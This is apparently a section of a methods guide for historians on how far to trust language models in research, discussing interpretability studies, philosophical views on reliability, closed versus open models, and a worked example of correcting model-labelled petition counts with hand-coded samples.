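*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared a fully trained autoencoder with versions that had parts kept at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted, against 0.90 for the fully trained one, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's knowledge. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four methods found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth found 43%.

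The comparison with random values is a little less damaging than it looks, because the directions in the best-performing version could still learn. Each could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8, which allows a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that starting point. The results on artificial data are harder to discount.

Both teams conclude that the usual scores aren't enough, but neither claims that all features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues also found a difference the scores don't capture, which is that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. These results don't refute the account of known names, because Lindsey and colleagues used a different kind of dictionary and tested their features by changing them.

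A historian who finds a feature labelled "anachronism" should repeat the search on a randomised copy of the model. She should also test the feature on anachronisms that have no words in common. If it responds to "satraps" in a Roman decree but not to "potato" in a medieval recipe, the label is wrong.

### What graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model, built from features. Where the copy differs from the original, the graph includes an error term that nobody can interpret. The graph also treats as fixed which earlier tokens the model attended to. In a historical argument, the most important step may be connecting a date on one page with a name on another, and the graph could show the result of that connection without explaining why the model made it.

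*Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a third-party summary of the paper by Lindsey and colleagues, reports that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. Their published examples come from the cases that worked, which is reasonable for a study of what the method can find, but they are not a random sample of how Haiku reaches its answers.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

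Even a complete account of a network may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They then searched for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. The network was small enough for them to test every candidate, and 85 worked perfectly. On average, each of these circuits could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in more than 500 ways.

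The interpretations can differ on how the network computes the answer as well as where. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are, or it could produce identical outputs by checking separately whether each input is the only 1.

One reply is that such toy networks have far more capacity than their task needs. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, and language models perform many tasks. But no network in their main experiment had only one circuit interpretation, and they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

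Yavuz found a version of it in real language models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set of 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it on their own, judging by the logits.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two equally simple explanations mirror each other, so no preference for simplicity can decide between them.

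A more promising reply is that different circuits may describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a task of copying a repeated sequence. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, but they worked nearly as well on other tokens. A core shared by most of the circuits reproduced at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. The team also trained networks that used two different rules, and its tests detected the difference.

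Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this is always so. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", using thousands of combinations of settings from published research. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a statement about how the model did this. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. What the circuits did was also almost unrelated, with a kappa of 0.015.

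Some of the 73% comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers mattered, the statements differed 27% of the time. That is much lower, but still a lot of disagreement about something so basic. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one old model and one task, and more than half of the surviving results used the same measure of success.

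More data may resolve some of these disagreements. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that circuits can change when researchers resample the prompts, and distinguishes this instability from cases where no amount of data could single out one explanation. A researcher should therefore repeat the search with several prompt samples and reasonable settings. She can then report the connections that appear in most runs, as Makou and colleagues suggest, and how often her main conclusion changed.

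A historian may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view in which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. If two circuits both imply that the model will misdate letters that lack a place name, the historian can act on that prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that a claim of usefulness also needs a comparison with chance and a margin of error. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs because of a statistical mistake.

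### Tracing a verdict on a forgery

The studies described here trace how models produce answers such as dates, capital cities, sums and copied sequences. None traces how a model judges whether a charter is genuine or a philosophical argument is sound. Those judgments draw on many pieces of evidence, and there may be no short chain of features that explains them.

A historian could still use patching to study a narrow part of an answer. In the Donation of Constantine, Valla objected to the word "satraps", which didn't belong in a Roman imperial decree. In a hypothetical experiment, the historian gives an open model a passage from the Donation with its title and asks whether it is forged or genuine. She then writes an altered prompt with a made-up title and an unobjectionable word in place of "satraps". The score is the logit for "forged" minus the logit for "genuine". She repeats the experiment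 with an unpublished charter that contains a different anachronism.

| Document | Original | Altered | After copying at the title | After copying at the suspicious word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 (90% recovery) | −0.5 (10%) |
| Unpublished charter | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 (10%) | 1.4 (80%) |

These results would suggest that the model judges the Donation a forgery because it recognizes the name, but that it can also respond to a suspicious word in a document it was not trained on. The charter row is more relevant to her research.

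She would still have to find out whether the score depends on the word being an anachronism or just on its being rare. She could replace it with an equally rare word that was in use at the time. If the score stays near 2.0, it probably depends on rarity. This test needs no access to the activations, and she should run it before spending weeks on patching.

If the model passes, she can predict that it will also catch other kinds of anachronism, such as an office that didn't exist yet. One charter isn't enough to confirm this, so she needs to test the model on a set of genuine charters and altered copies, with the answers recorded in advance. Its error rate on that set will show how far she can rely on it.

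## Deciding how much evidence a research use requires

A historian who tests a model on genuine and altered charters learns how often it classifies them correctly, but she may still have little idea how it does so. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify believing the model's next result, or whether someone must also understand how the model produces its results.

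### The case for a good record

A process is epistemically opaque to anyone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. Most large computations are opaque to everyone in this sense. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that researchers can still be justified in believing the results. On their view, computational reliabilism, it is enough that the result came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from a bad machine is luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good one today, the next cup will probably be good too, and we can expect this without taking the machine apart.

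Someone still has to establish that the machine is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four ways to do this for computer simulations. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations, test whether differently built models agree, look at how similar methods have performed, and ask experts. In one of their examples, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak but differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect. This comparison gives researchers more reason to trust the predicted date of the peak than the predicted number of people affected.

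Language models offer less evidence of their reliability. There is no equation for dating a charter, so researchers can't check whether the model solved one correctly. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they learned from the same texts, and researchers have not used them for long. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on comparing the model's answers with known ones.

That comparison can mislead. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". His example is a program that sorted about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, which means it would correctly rank a pair of photos, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When its designers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found a real pattern in the photos.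 But whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the program didn't take into account. Durán concludes that its output doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal.

This is a good argument against trusting a score, but it doesn't show that the designers needed to understand the mechanism. A full list of the facial features the program used wouldn't have justified its verdicts either. The program was good at telling two sets of photos apart, and its designers mistook this for an ability to detect criminality. A historian would make the same mistake if she took a model's high score on a school exam as evidence of skill at archival research.

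### The case for knowing the mechanism

A model's track record is also evidence only about cases like the ones tested. In 2023, Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on logic problems. It solved new problems from the same procedure almost perfectly, but did much worse on problems generated by a slightly different procedure, falling close to chance on the hard ones. People couldn't see any overall difference between the two sets. BERT had learned statistical patterns that happened to correlate with the right answers in the first set.

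BERT is tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how often a 2026 model fails this way. But a historian who tests a model on one county's letters and then uses it on another's takes the same kind of risk. If she knew the model relied on the layout of a particular clerk's letters, she could predict the failure.

Alvarado (2024) raises a related objection in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. According to Rathkopf's *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), Alvarado argues that rigorous uses require knowing how and why a model fails. Alvarado considers this generally impossible for deep neural networks because nobody can trace an error to a particular step.

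Rathkopf argues that when researchers decide whether to use these models for rigorous work, they should judge the whole procedure, including the checks, instead of the model alone. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, sometimes invents a compact structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. The system generates several candidates, ranks them with penalties for physically implausible features, and gives each region of the top-ranked candidate a confidence score. Its developers tested those scores on proteins the model hadn't trained on. Biologists can therefore discount regions with low scores, even though nobody can say which step in the network invented them.

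This seems the best of the three positions, but Rathkopf says that such checks need mature knowledge of the subject from some other source. That condition matters a great deal outside the natural sciences. A historian extracting dates from letters can use such knowledge to reject any date after the writer's death, but she has nothing comparable for deciding whether a letter is ironic.

Knowing the mechanism has limits too, since several explanations may fit the same behaviour and none of them gives an error rate.

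### Finding a claim and justifying it

The dispute doesn't matter for some uses. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies an old distinction between discovering a claim and justifying it. He argues that opacity is a problem mainly when researchers treat a model's output as a finding, and does little harm when they use it only to decide where to look.

In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between two kinds of properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one from the other, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After working out which three properties the network depended on most, they guessed at a formula, found counterexamples, revised it and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would still be true even if the network had been right for bad reasons.

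His other case is closer to historical work because it doesn't end in a proof. A network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists then looked for physical quantities that matched the network's predictions and found three that the theory had left out. The case for the revised theory rests on physics and on the theory's own predictions. In the same way, Chabot's diary supports the attribution of the Yale sketchbook regardless of how the model found him.

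The distinction is less clear than Duede suggests. Rathkopf points out that researchers decide which leads to pursue partly by how reliable they think the source is. A model also shapes a project by what it fails to suggest. If it never suggests that a woman wrote an anonymous pamphlet, each lead may be harmless, but a book based on them will leave out women.

Duede also says that accuracy on test cases usually falls short of what a discipline requires as justification, and that findings taken directly from a network generally need transparency. That is too strict for one common use, in which a social scientist corrects a model's labels with a random sample of human ones. The model's labels contribute to the result, but the human sample justifies it, so she doesn't need to know how the model works.

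### Choosing between the two kinds of evidence

| | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How often is the model right on material like this? | What in the text or the computation produced this answer? |
| Cost | Usually days of expert labelling and a small bill for running the model | Often weeks of specialist work |
| How far it generalizes | To cases chosen the same way, with the same version of the model | To other prompts if the experiments work there too, and to other models only after new tests |
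| Who can obtain it | Anyone who can run the model and label the cases | People with access to the weights or activations |

Most scholars should start with behavioural evidence, because they need an error rate whatever else they learn. Internal evidence is most useful for suggesting failures that nobody thought to test for. Testing the outputs is then usually the quickest way to find out whether a suggested failure matters.

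### Closed models and silent updates

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models, as companies now provide them, are unsuitable for most research that draws general conclusions about models.

Companies change models, sometimes without saying so, and withdraw old ones. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that study because both versions have been withdrawn.

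A closed product may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search to the language model, so an outsider can't tell which part produced an answer. Companies withhold most of the model's probabilities and all of its activations, so outside researchers can't collect internal evidence. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep a fixed copy and inspect it. Those without the hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States or its European counterpart, eDIF, which provide free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

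Michaelov and colleagues accept using closed models to show that a system can do something at least once, since one success is enough, and to propose solutions that people then check by other means. Humphries could therefore use a closed model to find Chabot.

Their argument concerns claims about models, but many scholars only want to make claims about documents. Suppose a company updates a model while it is labelling letters for a historian. If she saved the labels and hand-coded a random sample of the letters, she can still correct the overall estimate, because the sample contains both versions' errors in roughly the right proportions. The update does more damage if she estimated the errors before labelling began. It can also distort comparisons. If the model labels letters from the 1830s on Monday and the 1840s on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a historical change. She should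 send the letters in random order and correct each decade separately.

Researchers who study an open model can't assume that a closed one works the same way. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and a closed product may have a filter or hidden instruction that the open one lacks. But a finding about the open model can help a historian decide what to test in the closed one. If the open model classifies letters by the writer's occupation, she can change the occupations in 50 letters and see whether the closed model's labels change. If they do, those 50 letters are her evidence that the closed model has the same weakness.

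### A standard for each use

A lead that someone will check needs no minimum accuracy, as long as checking is easy enough to make the search worthwhile. But it has to be something the model found. A claim that the archive contains nothing on a topic doesn't count, because checking it would mean searching the archive again.

A researcher who uses hand-labeled documents to correct a model's measurements needs a random sample of them large enough to support her claim. The model's accuracy affects how many documents she has to label, but it doesn't have to reach a fixed percentage. She should set the margin of error in advance and drop the model if hand-coding alone would do as well.

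The standard should be much higher when nobody will check the individual answers. Suppose a model sorts 40,000 letters and the historian will read only those it selects. She will never see its mistakes among the rest. Before relying on it, she should:

- set a limit on errors according to the harm they would do, and show with a random sample from the same archive that the model stays below it
- count errors separately for every group she intends to compare
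- alter details in the letters to check that the answers follow the relevant ones
- keep the version fixed, and test again if the material changes.

This is where internal evidence is worth the most, since it might reveal a kind of error too rare to appear in the sample.

Some judgments can't meet this standard. If experts disagree about whether an argument is sound, no one can measure the model's error rate. A scholar can treat the model's verdict as a suggestion and check the reasons given for it, but she shouldn't cite it as evidence.

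### A worked project: grievances in 5,000 petitions

In a hypothetical project, a historian has transcripts of 5,000 petitions to the House of Commons, half from the 1830s and half from the 1840s. She wants to know what people complained about and how that changed.

The claim that "grievances changed" is too vague to test, so she narrows it to the claim that a larger share of the petitions complained of expensive food in the 1840s than in the 1830s. This claim covers only the 5,000 petitions in the collection. She would need a different calculation to generalize to other petitions, because campaigners often circulated a text for others to copy.

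This is a measurement, so she plans to correct it with human labels. She will report a rise only if the whole 95% interval for the difference is above zero, and she wants a margin of about 5 points.

**Choosing a model.** She sets aside 100 petitions for writing the codebook and the prompt. She and a colleague code them separately, then revise the definitions until they agree on nearly all the petitions. On this set, a leading closed model's labels differ from the agreed labels eight times, and an open-weight model's labels differ ten times. With so few cases, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

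She can work out what choosing the open model would cost if the difference is real. If d is the share of labels that are wrong in each decade, she needs roughly

n = 2d × (1.96 / 0.05)²

hand-coded petitions per decade. That is about 250 for the closed model (d = 0.08) and 300 for the open one (d = 0.10). The price of a model that other people can rerun is therefore about 100 more petitions to read, or perhaps a couple of days' work. She chooses the open model.

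For the test, she draws 300 petitions at random from each decade, leaving out the 100 she has already used. Her estimates now cover only the other 4,900, but she has human labels for the 100 and can add them back. The figures below ignore this small adjustment. She and her colleague code the sample without seeing the model's labels. The model codes every petition three times, and she keeps the majority label.

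| | 1830s | 1840s |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model marks, whole decade | 20% | 36% |
| Wrongly marked, out of 300 | 11 | 26 |
| Missed, out of 300 | 14 | 8 |
| Correction | +1 point | −6 points |
| Corrected share | 21% | 30% |

The model agrees with the historians on 541 of the 600 petitions, or 90%. On its labels alone, complaints about food rose by 16 points. After correction, the rise is 9 points. The differences between the human and machine labels have variances of about 0.083 in the 1830s and 0.110 in the 1840s, so the margin is

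1.96 × √((0.083 + 0.110) / 300) = 0.05

or 5 points. The interval runs from 4 to 14 points, which meets her threshold. A second prompt that she wrote before the test gives a corrected rise of 8 points, and she publishes both.

With the 600 human labels alone, the margin would have been about 6.9 points, and she would still have found a rise. To reduce it to 5 points by hand, she would have had to read nearly 1,200 petitions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating complementarity as one sign of reliability, meaning that people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Her project is a modest example, since the model saved her from reading nearly 600 more petitions.

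Of the 26 petitions from the 1840s that the model wrongly marked, 19 came from farmers defending the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. These farmers discussed the price of bread at length but weren't complaining that it was too high. To check whether the references to bread caused the errors, the researcher rewrites 40 petitions against the Corn Laws as defences of them, keeping those references. The model still marks 29 of the 40.

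Because the model is open, a specialist could use activation patching to find out whether the petitioners' request affects the label. If it doesn't, the model may also mistake a defence of church taxes for a complaint about them. The historian skips the patching because she can check for that mistake by reading some petitions about church taxes, and because patching wouldn't change her 9 points or their margin. She also leaves the prompt alone, because rewriting it in response to these errors would require her to draw and code a new sample.

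Her decision would be harder if she wanted to run the model on 200,000 petitions from other archives. Understanding the error might then help her identify which archives to worry about. Even so, she should first hand-code a sample from each archive.

She decides to report the rise in complaints about food but not to treat the label on any single petition as fact, because about one in ten labels is wrong. A local historian who wants to know what one town complained about should read that town's petition.

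The model also marks 40 petitions as complaints about the window tax. She treats these as leads, reads them all, and finds that 34 were marked correctly. She reports that "at least 34" of the 5,000 petitions complained of this tax, because the model may have missed others. It missed none in the 600 hand-coded petitions, but that is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.5% among the petitions it didn't mark, or some 25 missed complaints.

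**What to record.** Michaelov and colleagues recommend noting where and when a researcher downloaded a model, keeping a copy if possible, and reporting the software and hardware, which can also affect the output. For this project, she should keep:

- the exact version of the model and the numerical precision at which she ran it
- both prompts, the codebook, and the prompts and models she rejected
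- the temperature, the limit on the length of the reasoning trace, and the dates of all three runs
- every output, including the traces, and not just the majority labels
- the list of sampled petitions, the code that drew it, and each historian's labels from before they discussed them
- a dated copy of the claim and threshold, written before the test.

With a closed model, she couldn't keep a copy of the model or record its numerical precision, which companies rarely disclose. She might see only a summary of each trace, or none of it. She should then also record whether she used the chat website or the programming interface, and run the same 50 petitions at the start and end of the job to look for signs that the model had been updated.

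Other scholars can also use these files to test a different historical interpretation from hers. Someone who thinks a farmer's complaint about cheap grain belongs in the same category as a weaver's complaint about expensive bread can relabel the 600 petitions and recalculate the rise without running the model again.
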